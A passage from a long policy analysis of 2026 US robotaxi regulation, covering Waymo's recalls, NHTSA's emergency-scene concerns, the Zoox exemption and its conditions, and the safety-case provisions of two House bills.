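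A simple test before the freeway launch would probably have caught the Phoenix failure. Road crews use standard signs and cones, and if five cars drove past closure signs in one day, a few runs at a closed ramp on a track should have produced the same error. The Bay Area failure would have been harder to reproduce if it happened only when the car was also avoiding something else. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Waymo already puts its cars through closed-course trials and phased road testing before it expands. The public cannot know whether those trials omitted a closed ramp or the cars passed them and failed later.

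### Entering emergency scenes

On 8 July 2026 Jonathan Morrison of NHTSA wrote to every developer of driverless cars about a pattern the agency had identified over several months. Automated vehicles had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. NHTSA (2026) wrote that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases.'" Morrison in effect criticized the vehicles' technical design by calling the problem a "functional insufficiency", an engineering term for a system that works as its developers intended but cannot cope with a situation it will meet.

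In the letter, Morrison named no company, gave no count of incidents and set no deadline for a repair. He asked only for meetings by the end of the month and reminded developers that NHTSA could use its enforcement powers. A week later, he told Bloomberg that firefighters do not bring extra people to move a stranded car. *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) reports that the city's mayor, Daniel Lurie, who had promoted Waymo's growth there, endorsed a bill in Congress on the subject that same month.

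Four months after the letter, a Waymo car in San Francisco tried to overtake highway patrol officers who were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. It briefly drove onto the shoulder, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). On 19 November, alongside the recall for closed lanes, Waymo filed another because a car that had stopped for a police officer's hand signal might not stay stopped. This recall also covered 4,488 cars, and Waymo had corrected the software before filing. It is too early to tell whether the correction will last.

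Some emergency-scene tests would be simple. An agency could park a fire engine on a track, light flares and check that the car keeps away. Responses to officers' gestures are harder to test because the gestures vary much more, and the right response may be to reverse, mount a kerb or wait, depending on what the crew needs.

With the hand-signal fault, as with the school-bus fault, the car stopped correctly and then set off too early, much as the Cruise car did in San Francisco. An examiner who ended the test as soon as the car stopped would have passed all three cars.

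### What Waymo's crash record measures

Waymo says its cars are involved in 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers. When it announced the school-bus recall, it also said it had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, or about 92 percent fewer, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025).

Both figures come from the company, whose researchers have published their method. In a 2025 paper, Kristofer Kusano and other Waymo employees examined 56.7 million miles driven without a human driver up to January 2025. They took Waymo's crashes from its reports under the Standing General Order and compared them with human crashes among similar vehicles, on similar types of road, in the same places. Intersection crashes with other vehicles that caused an injury were 96 percent rarer, with a margin of error from 87 to 99 percent. This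 comparison is much fairer than the one Reuters criticised Tesla for, and the difference is too large to be due to chance.

The comparison still calls for caution. Outsiders can check the crashes because NHTSA publishes the reports, but they have to rely on Waymo for the mileage. Human drivers leave many minor crashes unreported, so researchers have to estimate part of the human total, which makes the comparison firmer for serious crashes than for minor ones. By the calculation behind the 275-million-mile threshold, even 56.7 million miles without a death would not rule out a death rate nearly five times the human one. All those miles predate Waymo's public freeway service, so the paper provides no evidence about how the vehicles handle closed freeway lanes.

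An automated car could be much safer than human drivers on average and still be more dangerous in one situation. Suppose, hypothetically, that human drivers would have 100 serious crashes over some distance, one of them in a closed freeway lane, and that a robotaxi fleet would have five over the same distance, three of them in closed lanes. The fleet would have 95 percent fewer serious crashes overall but would be three times as dangerous to road workers. Further improvements in ordinary traffic would lower its overall crash rate without making road workers safer.

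Crash statistics also omit near misses. The closed-lane incidents in autumn 2026 and the bus passes in Waymo's recall report caused no collision, so they would not appear in a comparison of crash rates, however often they happened. The Standing General Order requires reports only of crashes, so NHTSA had to open an investigation to get details of the school-bus violations from Waymo. Waymo already logs its cars' movements, so a duty to report every entry into a closed lane or pass of a stopped school bus would add little work.

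Human drivers' mistakes are also more independent of one another than those of Waymo's cars. A driver who misreads a row of cones is usually the only one to do so, but seven Waymo cars made that error on the same day. The fleet covered by these recalls grew from 3,067 to 4,488 cars in less than a year, so a fault with the same frequency per car now occurs about 50% more often. However, one good update can remove the error from every car.

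If the published safety record is roughly right, taking the whole fleet off the road over the school bus problem would probably have caused more injuries than it prevented. That does not justify leaving the cars near schools at loading time, because most of the safety benefit comes from other hours and streets, and Waymo could have kept it while avoiding the buses. California's freeway order followed the same logic.

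### Fodouop's proposal to revise the rules after each crash

*The Road to Optimal Safety* (Fodouop 2023) proposes "crash-adaptive regulation", in which NHTSA would collect detailed driving data after each crash, reconstruct the event in simulation, and determine whether a stricter but still reasonable safety requirement would have prevented it. If so, the agency would tighten its standard for everyone. Developers already do this with their own software. Waymo's engineers have also reconstructed dozens of fatal Arizona crashes in simulation and replaced the human driver with their driving system.

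Fodouop thought the tools made NHTSA a better judge of driving software than a jury. Shavell's factors had favoured the courts when people drove, but an automated car records what it detected and did, and a regulator that could replay the record would no longer know less than the company. A jury would struggle with a model that engineers had trained to perform well overall, because it is hard to connect one training decision with one injury. The Key Largo jury did reach a verdict two years later, but the case concerned driver assistance, and the jury did not establish how the software had failed.

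Fodouop also doubted that developers would keep improving if regulators left them alone. A company whose cars are clearly safer than human drivers may settle for "good enough" and use the comparison to resist further demands. Waymo cites its safety record when it announces recalls, but it issued those recalls over faults that had injured nobody, so they are weak evidence that it has stopped trying to improve. Its refusal to avoid school districts fits Fodouop's worry better.

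If NHTSA had applied the proposal only to crashes, it would have missed the failures behind the recalls in this section. It would also have to start from violations and near misses, and it could use the same data to do so. Simulation has limits too. Waymo validated its school-bus update before releasing it, with more data than NHTSA is ever likely to have, and the incidents continued. An agency that replayed the recorded events might well have approved the update, because a repair that works on past cases can fail on a slightly different one.

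The law is another obstacle, because NHTSA normally has to publish a proposed standard, take comments and justify the final version, and a company can then sue. The agency could not do this after every crash, especially with its reduced staff. A standing rule that required developers to pass a library of scenarios, with a quicker procedure for adding new ones, would preserve most of the idea. Congress might have to authorise that procedure.

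### NHTSA's plan for driving tests

NHTSA has started work on standards for how automated vehicles drive. In the interview published as Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026), Morrison said the agency would begin by asking the public and the industry to help identify "behavioral competencies" and tests to measure them. He wanted to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. He said a manufacturer should be able to know "with certainty" whether its vehicle meets the requirements.

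*America Leads* (U.S. Department of Transportation, 2026), the national strategy of September 2026, covers the period to 2030 and repeats the commitment. Fischer reports that the first formal step will be an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, which agencies use only to ask questions. NHTSA would still have to draft a proposal, collect comments and issue a final rule, all in little more than two years. The strategy, which is not binding, also describes the voluntary guidance that NHTSA is preparing. The guidance should cover remote operators, wireless updates and dealings with emergency crews, all of which played a part in Waymo's troubles.

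The agency's research is further along than its rules. In its March report to Congress, NHTSA (2026) described track tests that use augmented reality to mix virtual objects with real ones, and an independent trip recorder that would let the agency check what a car perceived against what was there. The new rulemakings in the same report were meant to adapt old standards for lights, windscreen wipers, defrosters and gear-shift interlocks to cars without manual controls.

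"A car that has stopped for a school bus must not move until the stop arm retracts" would make a good objective standard. Anyone with a school bus could test it, and developers could choose how their software complies. But it would have prevented Waymo's fault only if it had applied to every software release, not just to the car as originally built. Self-certification could cover each release if the company had to rerun the tests and keep the results.

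If developers have the certainty Morrison wants and know exactly where the cones will stand, they can tune the software to that layout, and the car may still fail on a real road. Augmented reality could help by letting NHTSA publish the range of layouts and draw a new one for each test. The agency would need to show that every draw was equally fair, since the Safety Act requires objective standards and a company that failed would probably sue.

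A federal standard can displace state rules, so a company that passed a federal test for construction zones might also challenge a freeway order like California's. California could answer that it was deciding who may drive on its roads, which the strategy leaves to the states. NHTSA could prevent the dispute by stating in the rule that passing the test does not limit a state's power to restrict where a fleet operates.

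## Zoox in 2026: federal review of a robotaxi without manual controls

Waymo opened its freeway service without asking NHTSA for permission, because its cars have ordinary controls. Zoox, which Amazon owns, builds a box-shaped electric robotaxi with two rows of seats facing each other and no controls for a driver. Several federal standards assume that a vehicle has a driver, so Zoox had to ask NHTSA for permission. On 30 July 2026 NHTSA announced that Zoox could build up to 2,500 of these vehicles a year for two years and charge for rides in them, subject to state and local approval. This was the first such permission for a robotaxi without manual controls.

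### How a company gets an exemption

Section 30113 of the Safety Act (49 U.S.C. 30113) lets NHTSA temporarily exempt vehicles from safety standards, under a process set out in its Part 555 regulations. A company needs an exemption only if its vehicle does not meet a standard, regardless of what its software does.

NHTSA's *Interim Part 555 Guidance and Enhanced Application Instructions* lists four grounds for an exemption. A manufacturer that makes fewer than 10,000 vehicles a year can claim economic hardship. Any manufacturer can apply to develop a new safety feature at least as safe as the standard it replaces, or a low-emission vehicle whose safety is not unreasonably lower. Zoox used the fourth ground, that complying would prevent the company from selling a vehicle at least as safe overall as vehicles that comply. NHTSA must also find that the exemption is in the public interest and consistent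 with the Safety Act. On every ground except hardship, a company can put no more than 2,500 exempt vehicles into commercial use in any 12 months, and the exemption lasts at most two years unless the company applies again and NHTSA renews it.

Bryant Walker Smith calls the exemption process prospective approval under another name, and the description fits. The company applies, the public comments, and NHTSA publishes a decision with its reasons. The company must justify the exemption, or the agency refuses it. In a recall dispute, NHTSA must instead show that a vehicle already on the road is defective.

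The process used to be very slow. NHTSA had spent years on several petitions without deciding them, according to Carrier Management (2026). NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) attributes the delays partly to long exchanges with applicants and partly to the way the agency set conditions. NHTSA used to write one fixed set of conditions for a vehicle's whole life, which made little sense for software that might start in one neighbourhood at low speed and later cover a city. Since June 2025, a grant can permanently require the company to accept continuing oversight, with the details in separate "operational authorizations" that NHTSA can rewrite as the system changes.

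### Zoox's first answer was to certify itself

Zoox first tried to do without an exemption. In July 2022 it announced that it had certified its vehicle as meeting the standards, according to *Federal regulators give Zoox an exemption for its custom-built robotaxis* (2025). Zoox said physical tests, simulations and engineering analyses supported the certification. NHTSA ordered it to explain the basis for the certification by 7 November. In its reply, Zoox added that it would own and run every vehicle itself, so it could fix any problem quickly. NHTSA was not satisfied and opened a formal inquiry in March 2023.

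The inquiry lasted 29 months and ended in something close to a settlement. In June 2025 Zoox applied for a demonstration exemption, a lighter permit for research and display that NHTSA had reserved for imported vehicles until that April. NHTSA granted it on 6 August and closed the inquiry the same day. The exemption covered every purpose-built Zoox on American roads and allowed the company to carry passengers but not charge them. NHTSA also required Zoox to remove or cover all statements that the vehicles complied with the standards.

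A year later Zoox received exemptions from parts of eight standards, although it had earlier certified that its vehicle met all of them. Tesla has since certified its Cybercab in much the same way. The cars can keep running during NHTSA's audit of that certification, which will end in February 2029 if it takes as long as the Zoox inquiry did.

### What NHTSA reviewed

Zoox applied for the commercial exemption on 22 August 2025 and received a decision 342 days later. The application took 201 days to reach a state in which NHTSA was willing to ask for comments. The docket, which NHTSA (2026) lists in its record of the grant, includes written answers to the agency's questions, an owner's manual, a guide for emergency crews and a set of confidential appendices. The public then had 30 days to comment, and NHTSA took another 111 days to decide.

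The federal review took eleven months, a long time for a start-up without revenue, but Zoox kept giving free rides in Las Vegas and San Francisco throughout. Its whole fleet was 105 vehicles in July 2026. If each had driven 50,000 miles a year during the review, ordinary drivers would have been involved in about 0.06 deaths over the same distance, so even a perfect robotaxi would have saved almost nobody by starting sooner. A review that held up thousands of vehicles would do more harm.

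The eight standards cover defrosting, wipers, lights, rear visibility, brakes, protection from hitting the interior, windows, and protection in a crash. The change NHTSA plans to the crash protection standard concerns warning labels, and Zoox had filed an airbag label with its application. Much of the equipment Zoox lacked is meant for a human driver. A wiper, for example, keeps a driver's view clear, so a driverless car doesn't need one as long as its sensors still work in the rain.

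None of the eight standards that NHTSA waived for the Zoox tests how a vehicle drives. *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*, a summary of the decision by the law firm Baker Donelson, quotes the agency's finding that the Zoox "would provide an equivalent level of safety" to a vehicle that meets those standards. Morrison made the limit of this finding fairly clear in a Reuters interview, published by Claims Journal as *Amazon's Zoox Wins First US Approval for Paid Robotaxis Without Human Controls* (2026). He said that the vehicle's systems exceeded the equivalent requirements, but that NHTSA still wanted "to make sure that the automated driving system will operate appropriately".

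So the approval is not a finding that the software drives safely. The agency would have had difficulty making one under this test, which compares an applicant's vehicle with others that may lawfully be sold. Those include robotaxis with steering wheels, and no federal standard covers their driving either.

The agency did have a way to ask about the software, through the public-interest finding and the conditions. Its guidance contains a long list of information that it considers helpful from any company whose vehicle drives itself. Some of the items are close to the questions that nobody asked before earlier crashes:

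| Information NHTSA would like | Earlier case where it would have helped |
|---|---|
| The hardest braking the system can command | Uber, which capped braking and delayed it by a second |
| How the vehicle detects a crash and whether stopping or pulling over suits the kind of road user it hit | Cruise, whose car pulled over with a woman underneath |
| How the system responds to construction and to police | Waymo, whose cars drove into closed lanes |
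| When the system may let the vehicle break traffic law | Waymo, whose cars drove on to clear the way for school buses |

Good answers to these questions would allow a reviewer to examine technical design in the full sense, but companies do not have to provide them. A company must describe how its windows or wipers depart from a standard, while NHTSA only suggests that it describe its sensors' blind spots, its safety case and its process for changing software. The agency says that fuller applications are more likely to succeed, which gives applicants some reason to provide this information. NHTSA based the list on what had helped in earlier reviews, but published it with the Zoox decision, too late for Zoox to use it.

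### What the objectors could see

NHTSA received 120 comments. *A robotaxi with no steering wheel just got the green light* (Funk and O'Neil, 2026) reported that Peter Kurdock, general counsel of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, complained of "no data behind the promises". TTD (2026), the transport workers' arm of the AFL-CIO union federation, strongly cautioned against approval and worried about the precedent. By contrast, Dalton argued in *Comments of the R Street Institute in RFC on Zoox Petition* that rules should concern outcomes and that an exemption lets regulators gather real-world safety data in a controlled way.

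Outsiders cannot easily judge Kurdock's complaint because Zoox asked NHTSA to keep parts of its application confidential, and the agency published a redacted version. The application may have contained little evidence, or the evidence may have been in the appendices that commenters could not read. Commenters were asked to evaluate the application with less information than the officials deciding on it. NHTSA could narrow that gap without revealing trade secrets, for example by publishing how many miles the software had driven and what incidents occurred.

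Two of Zoox's recalls involved software faults unrelated to the eight standards, which suggests what a closer review of the software might have looked for. In May 2025 the company recalled 270 driverless vehicles after one was in a crash in Las Vegas with nobody aboard. According to Carrier Management (2025), the software could misjudge what another car would do when that car approached slowly from the side and stopped. In July 2026, with the exemption still pending, Zoox recalled its fleet again because the software might not detect heavy smoke and could drive into an emergency scene.

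The second recall came within about three weeks of Morrison's letter to developers about emergency scenes. Zoox may have moved quickly partly because its application was pending before him. One recall can't establish that, but agencies have this kind of influence over companies waiting for their decisions.

### The conditions

Most of NHTSA's control over the driving software lies in the terms attached to the grant. Baker Donelson and Reuters describe the main ones:

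- Trained remote assistants must be available at all times, and all of them must be in the United States.
- The vehicles may not operate in adverse weather or carry children under eight without an older companion.
- Zoox must notify NHTSA of milestone releases of software and hardware.
- It must report every month on events such as disengagements of the driving system, lane departures and citations for moving violations.
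- After an incident it must supply crash data, video and police reports within set periods.
- It must publish maps of where the vehicles run, and may not sell them to the public.
- NHTSA can modify, suspend or revoke the authorisation at its discretion, and can order every vehicle to stop if it identifies an imminent safety risk.

The weather limit makes up for part of what the eight standards leave out. NHTSA waived the wiper requirement, which would not have tested the sensors, but kept the vehicles out of the conditions in which poor sensing would matter most.

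Several of these terms would have changed earlier cases. Cruise would have had to send video with the report that omitted the dragging. Waymo would have had to include its police citations for illegally passing school buses in a monthly report to NHTSA, even though no crash occurred. NHTSA has much the same power over Zoox as California had over Cruise, and Morrison told Reuters that the agency could "pull the exemption" over major safety issues.

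The authorisation also lets NHTSA continue its review after release. Under the guidance, a company that wants to operate in new places or add new capabilities asks for a modified authorisation, and NHTSA can compare the request with the monthly reports. Waymo decided for itself when its cars were ready for freeways, but a company in Zoox's position would probably have to ask the agency, which would by then know how often the company's vehicles left their lanes on city streets. This is close to the staged approval that Danks and London proposed, and to AV STEP, the voluntary programme that NHTSA had withdrawn five weeks before granting the authorisation. Zoox, however, could not start charging fares without accepting the terms.

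Federal oversight of Zoox has weak points. The company must give notice of milestone releases but doesn't need permission for them, and much depends on what counts as a milestone. The Waymo release that caused the school-bus fault changed how the software predicted what other road users would do, and a company could easily regard such a change as routine. The public also has a smaller formal role after the grant. NHTSA will publish each authorisation, but the guidance describes no comment period for later ones, even if they let the vehicles into a new city or onto faster roads. The guidance also doesn't commit the agency to publishing the monthly reports. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that insurers fund, has complained that most companies don't report how many miles their automated vehicles drive, a figure needed to calculate a crash rate.

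The cap limits the harm less than it might seem to. Two years of production at the cap would put 5,000 vehicles on the road. At 50,000 miles each, they would cover 250 million miles a year. By RAND's formula, that is roughly how far a fleet must drive without a death to show that it is no deadlier than human drivers. A fleet as deadly as human drivers would be expected to kill about three people over that distance. NHTSA can keep the initial deployment small more effectively through the authorisation, which can restrict the vehicles to a few places however many Zoox builds.

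### A missing pedal is a poor reason for a review

If Zoox put the same software into a car with ordinary controls, the risk to a cyclist alongside would be the same, but Zoox would need no exemption and could choose its own weather limits, subject to any state requirements.

There is some reason for a lack of manual controls to trigger federal review. Without them, a firefighter cannot climb in and drive a stalled vehicle out of the way, and nobody can drive it home after a fault. NHTSA reasonably asks applicants how emergency crews would move their vehicles. But these problems arise after the car has stopped. A brake pedal does not make a robotaxi safer while it is driving with nobody in the front seat to use it.

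The trigger for federal review is a bad way to decide which companies to review first. When NHTSA approved Zoox, Waymo had just recalled 3,871 cars, about 37 times as many as Zoox had. Waymo's fleet drives on freeways, yet none of those cars had needed federal approval. Meanwhile, Robomart, a newcomer, needs NHTSA's approval for a driverless vehicle that is legally classed as low-speed, and the agency is considering its application.

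Companies can also avoid this review. A developer that doesn't want to file monthly reports can keep a steering wheel, even if nobody will use it. One that wants a cabin without manual controls can certify that the standards its design would not meet don't apply, as Zoox did in 2022, and leave NHTSA to contest the claim. The agency then has to start from the company's interpretation of the rules, often after the vehicles are in use, so regulation is again ex post.

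Even with an imperfect trigger, the exemption process gives NHTSA data and supervision it would otherwise lack, which is the best reason to keep it. Baker Donelson reports that NHTSA wants the data partly to help develop a national standard for automated driving. But a standard based mainly on fleets without pedals would draw on a small, unusual sample unless the agency obtained comparable data from Waymo.

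### If the manual-control rules go

NHTSA is already rewriting the standards that brought Zoox to its door. In March 2026 it proposed that the rules on wipers and defrosting should no longer apply to automated vehicles without manual controls, and in June it proposed to adapt the brake standard so that such vehicles need no pedal. PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Delays Event Data Recorder Mandate Until 2031* lists a later proposal on lights. Set against the eight standards in the Zoox grant, the changes look like this:

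| Standard | Subject | Position of the planned change |
|---|---|---|
| 103 and 104 | Defrosting, wipers and washers | Proposed in March 2026 |
| 135 | Brakes | Proposed in June 2026 |
| 108 | Lights | Proposed, with comments due by 25 November 2026 |
| 111 | Mirrors and rear view | Announced in July 2026 |
| 201 and 208 | Interior impact and crash protection | Announced in July 2026, for sun visors and warning labels |
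| 205 | Windows | Not in the list NHTSA published in July 2026 |

NHTSA says that once the work is complete, individual exemptions "may no longer be necessary". If the work also covers the windows, a company like Zoox could certify its next vehicle and start service. The 2,500 cap would not apply, and neither would the monthly reports, the weather limits or the federal power to stop the fleet, which exist only as terms of an exemption. Vehicles built under the exemption remain subject to its terms for life, so for a while Zoox might have to file reports on its older robotaxis but not on identical newer ones. Zoox could petition NHTSA to remove that difference, and would have a good argument.

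Each proposal is sensible on its own. Morrison is right that the people who wrote these rules decades ago could not have foreseen a car that needs no mirrors, and it would be odd to keep a wiper requirement only to waive it. NHTSA says each proposal would preserve the safety performance that the present standard requires, so a car without a brake pedal would still have to meet the same braking performance.

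NHTSA would excuse a vehicle from the wiper rule because an automated driving system has taken the driver's place, but no standard tests whether that system can drive. Morrison's target for performance standards is January 2029, and the three-year, $5m consortium that NHTSA announced in July 2026 to gather data for them would run until about mid-2029. The manual-control rules could take effect well before then, since several have already been through the proposal stage. If they did, the only robotaxis that now get a federal review before commercial service would go without one until the performance standards were in place.

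NHTSA could keep some of the oversight it gained over Zoox. It is already drafting a regulation to make its crash-reporting order permanent, and it could also require monthly reports, video and release notices from every driverless fleet, whether or not the cars have pedals. This would cover Waymo, which matters far more than Zoox. NHTSA would still need a new law to refuse permission to vehicles that meet every standard.

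The other option is to keep the pedal requirement until the first driving standard takes effect. Developers would object, with some reason, because each could then deploy at most 2,500 vehicles a year under an exemption until 2029 or later. Amazon hopes eventually to build as many as 10,000 a year, and at that rate it could put only a quarter of them into service.

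## The safety-case bills of 2026

NHTSA can demand a recall of a dangerous robotaxi, but it cannot keep one that meets every existing standard off the road. Two bills before the House of Representatives in 2026 would not change this, but they would require developers to write a safety case before releasing an automated driving system. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 (H.R. 7390) covers automated vehicles of every size, and the BUILD America 250 Act (H.R. 8870), a $580bn transport funding bill, covers driverless trucks and other commercial vehicles. Neither bill has become law. AV STEP would have required the same kind of document, but only from companies that volunteered.

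### How a safety case is built

A safety case begins with a claim that could turn out to be false. The developer supports it with evidence, such as test results, simulations and records from the road, and with an argument for why the evidence is good enough.

Suppose a developer claims that its car will not pass a school bus whose stop arm is out. The claim is true only if the car recognises the bus, stops, stays stopped until the arm retracts, and still does all this after every software update. Each of these claims needs its own evidence. Recordings of buses in the rain or half hidden by a lorry might show that the car recognises them, and track runs with an ambulance waiting behind might show that it does not drive off early. The developer also has to explain why these situations cover the ones that matter, and acknowledge what they leave out.

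For example, the developer may have logged 3,000 encounters with stopped buses and no illegal passes. By RAND's formula, that record does not rule out a failure rate of one in 1,000. At that rate, a fleet that met 1,000 stopped buses every school day could illegally pass about one a day. An honest developer would state this in the safety case and give another reason to expect a lower rate, such as separate code that holds the brakes on while the bus's stop arm is out.

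A test result is only one item of evidence in a safety case. It shows what one version of the software did on a particular track, and the developer still has to argue that the car will behave the same way elsewhere and after the next update. The safety case is only the developer's argument, and approval is a separate decision that an outside regulator can base on it.

### UL 4600

The best-known standard for safety cases for automated vehicles is UL 4600, which the American standards organisation Underwriters Laboratories first published in 2020. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, led the drafting. UL 4600 lists topics that a safety case must cover, along with common mistakes, and the developer must address each topic that applies. It does not specify which sensors a car needs, how many miles it must drive or how low the risk must be.

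Someone independent of the design team must also assess the case, although that person can work for the same company. After release, the developer must keep checking its claims against what happens on the road, using "safety performance indicators", which are measurements chosen to show when a claim is no longer true. In the school bus example, a single illegal pass would reopen the case.

When NHTSA declined in 2020 to evaluate developers' self-assessments, it said there was no agreed way to do so. UL 4600 partly solves that problem, because an examiner can check a safety case against the standard's list of topics. However, a complete case can still reach the wrong conclusion. No federal law requires developers to follow UL 4600, and the SELF DRIVE Act does not mention it.

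### What the SELF DRIVE Act would require

The current version of the bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7390* (2026), dated February. It would prohibit a manufacturer from selling an automated driving system, or a vehicle that has one, without first developing a safety case. The case has to support the manufacturer's own conclusion that the system "meets the need for motor vehicle safety". It must include:

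- the hardware and software, including the brakes, computers, sensors and backup systems
- the operational design domain, and how the system drives within it
- the engineering methods, including the analysis of hazards
- an analysis of how safely the system performs, with the criteria the manufacturer used to judge it
- how the system anticipates and responds to a potential crash
- any equipment that warns nearby road users when the vehicle makes a safety stop
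- how the vehicle meets a list of competencies.

The competencies include detecting pedestrians and cyclists, responding to emergency crews and school buses, obeying state and local traffic law, and stopping safely when the vehicle cannot continue. The manufacturer must also describe its cybersecurity plan.

The bill would require developers to write down much more about technical design than federal law does now. Uber would have had to describe how its system responded to a potential crash, and that description should have included the one-second pause. Cruise might have had to explain what its car did after hitting someone. But the manufacturer chooses its own criteria for acceptable performance, and the bill sets no benchmark for them, not even the performance of an average human driver.

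The bill also makes it optional for a manufacturer to describe how it checks software changes, monitors vehicles in service and investigates near misses. Some of this information would have been among the most useful in Waymo's case, where a software change introduced the school bus fault and the company found it by monitoring. The manufacturer would need a safety case for "each ADS version", but the bill does not define a version. If the term covers only major redesigns, a release like Waymo's might not need a new case.

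The manufacturer would keep the safety case and give it to NHTSA on request under section 30166 of the Safety Act. NHTSA already uses that section to demand information, including crash reports under its Standing General Order, so it could probably order every developer to submit its safety case without waiting for a crash. The bill would not require NHTSA to request the safety cases or read those it received. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade Legislative Markup on February 10, 2026* (2026), a staff memo, describes the safety case as outlining how a manufacturer demonstrates safety, but the bill would not require anyone outside the company to find that demonstration convincing.

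NHTSA would have until 30 September 2027 to turn the requirement into a Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard. A manufacturer that broke it would face the Safety Act's usual civil penalties. Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*, which analyses the January draft, points out that federal standards have to be objective, but the competencies depend on words such as "appropriately" and "necessary", on which a manufacturer and a regulator could reasonably disagree. NHTSA could easily show that a company had no safety case, or had left out a required part. It would have more trouble penalising a company for a complete but unconvincing one.

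The bill would also bar federal standards from requiring controls meant only for a human driver in a vehicle that always drives itself, provided that a passenger could order it to stop and then get out. Zoox went to NHTSA because of such a requirement. Under the bill, a company like Zoox could omit a brake pedal without applying for permission or accepting monthly reporting, and would instead write a safety case, which NHTSA might never request.

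### From the January draft to a 12–11 vote

Representatives Bob Latta, a Republican, and Debbie Dingell, a Democrat, released a discussion draft in January, the U.S. House of Representatives' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026). The February text differs in several ways:

| Subject | January draft | February substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering methods in the safety case | Had to include verification and validation, the checks that a system works as intended | Must include hazard analysis, with no mention of verification and validation |
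| Who is the driver | A bracketed line treated the automated system as the driver | No such line |
| Deadline for reporting a crash | 20 days, or 7 days after learning of it if later | 30 days, or 10 days after learning of it if later |
| Details in a crash report | Included whether the vehicle had begun its fallback procedure | No longer includes this |
| State laws | No list of protected laws | A list of protected laws |
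| Future standards | No report required | NHTSA must recommend standards for automated driving to Congress within four years |

Most of these changes help developers. Dropping verification and validation may not matter much in practice, since the manufacturer still has to analyse performance, but it removes an explicit duty to describe how the company checked its work. The fallback detail would have been useful after a crash like Cruise's, where the most harmful decision came after the first impact. The four-year report could eventually lead to driving standards, but NHTSA would only have to make recommendations.

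The subcommittee approved the bill by 12 votes to 11 on 10 February. According to Smart Cities Dive (2026), Dingell withdrew her sponsorship and voted against the bill, and opponents objected to its limits on state power and its weak reporting requirements. She still expected the two parties to agree on a law eventually. The House Transportation Committee left the bill out of its funding package in May. In the summer, the Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update* called it unlikely to pass in this Congress, which ends on 3 January 2027. The bill will lapse if it has not passed by then.

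### What would happen to state rules

Under the SELF DRIVE Act, a state could not prohibit a manufacturer, "in whole or in part", from selling or introducing an automated vehicle if the manufacturer had developed a safety case. States also could not require manufacturers to report serious crashes to them, but they would get access to a federal crash database, subject to federal rules on confidential business information.

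The February text protects state powers over traffic law, registration, insurance, inspections and congestion. It also protects state authority over how vehicles operate, but only if it is "unrelated to the design, construction, or performance" of the driving system. California barred Waymo from freeways because of how its cars performed, so this protection would probably not cover the order. California could still argue that it was restricting vehicles already in use, not their sale or introduction. Sidley thinks the same wording in the January draft may let states restrict vehicles in use, including by revoking an operating licence. Waymo would have a reason to sue, and a court would have to decide.

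Losing that power would weaken oversight, because California's permits were the fastest check on both Cruise and Waymo. The reporting limits would also have slowed the state. California suspended Cruise 22 days after the crash, but under a 30-day federal deadline it might not have had a written report by then, and it could not have demanded one itself.

Under the bill, whether a state loses power depends on a document that the state has no right to see. A developer would only have to write a safety case that met the requirements, and NHTSA would not have to confirm that it did. A state that doubted the safety case might have to go to court to see it.

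Complying with the bill would not exempt a company from common-law liability. The Safety Act already has a similar clause, and the Supreme Court held in *Geier* that it does not preserve every lawsuit. Still, a company would struggle to repeat Honda's argument from that case, because a rule that only requires a safety case does not deliberately preserve a choice between particular designs. Robotaxi passengers may have trouble suing for a different reason, since the bill does not stop a company from requiring them to settle disputes through private arbitration. A cyclist hit by the car would not have agreed to those terms. Brooks (2026), testifying for the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, asked Congress to forbid them.

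### The driverless-truck provisions

The BUILD America 250 Act would direct the Department of Transportation to write a safety standard for automated commercial vehicles within two years. Sidley's *The BUILD America 250 Act* explains that a manufacturer would certify its own compliance, using a safety case with these contents:

- descriptions of the main hardware and software
- the operational design domain
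- detailed engineering methods
- a cybersecurity plan
- further information about the system's processes and capabilities.

The truck provisions are stricter than the SELF DRIVE Act in several respects. The safety case would have to support the conclusion that the vehicle is at least as safe as one with a human driver. No developer could prove that statistically before release, but the company would still have to argue that its vehicle meets a fixed benchmark. The department would also make the Standing General Order's reporting rules permanent for these vehicles.

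| Question | SELF DRIVE Act (February) | BUILD America 250 truck provisions |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles covered | All vehicles at Levels 3 to 5 | Commercial vehicles at Levels 3 to 5, mostly over 10,000 pounds |
| Required level of safety | Meets "the need for motor vehicle safety" | At least as safe as a human-driven equivalent |
| Crash reports | Within 30 days or more, to a new database | Much the same as under the current order |
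| State rules | Limits the rules that states can keep | The department can override a particular state rule after a proceeding |
| Responsibility for driving | No provision | The manufacturer takes on a human driver's duties at Levels 4 and 5 |

Making the manufacturer responsible for a human driver's duties could help victims more than the safety case would. An injured person could argue that a careful driver would have stopped, without showing which part of the software was defective. This would avoid much of the expense that the Key Largo plaintiffs faced.

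According to *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026), the framework would require a human operator aboard any vehicle that carries hazardous materials or mainly children. Anyone who drives or monitors these vehicles remotely would need the proper licence and would have to work in the United States. A committee that includes industry, labour, insurers and safety advocates would recommend further rules, such as a limit on how many trucks one remote worker can be responsible for.

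This bill would protect state rules more than the SELF DRIVE Act would. The department can already override a state truck safety rule that is stricter than the federal one if the rule has no safety benefit, conflicts with federal rules or unreasonably burdens interstate commerce. The bill would make clear that this power extends to automated trucks. The department would have to consider each state rule individually and give its reasons, whereas the SELF DRIVE Act's ban on state rules would apply automatically.

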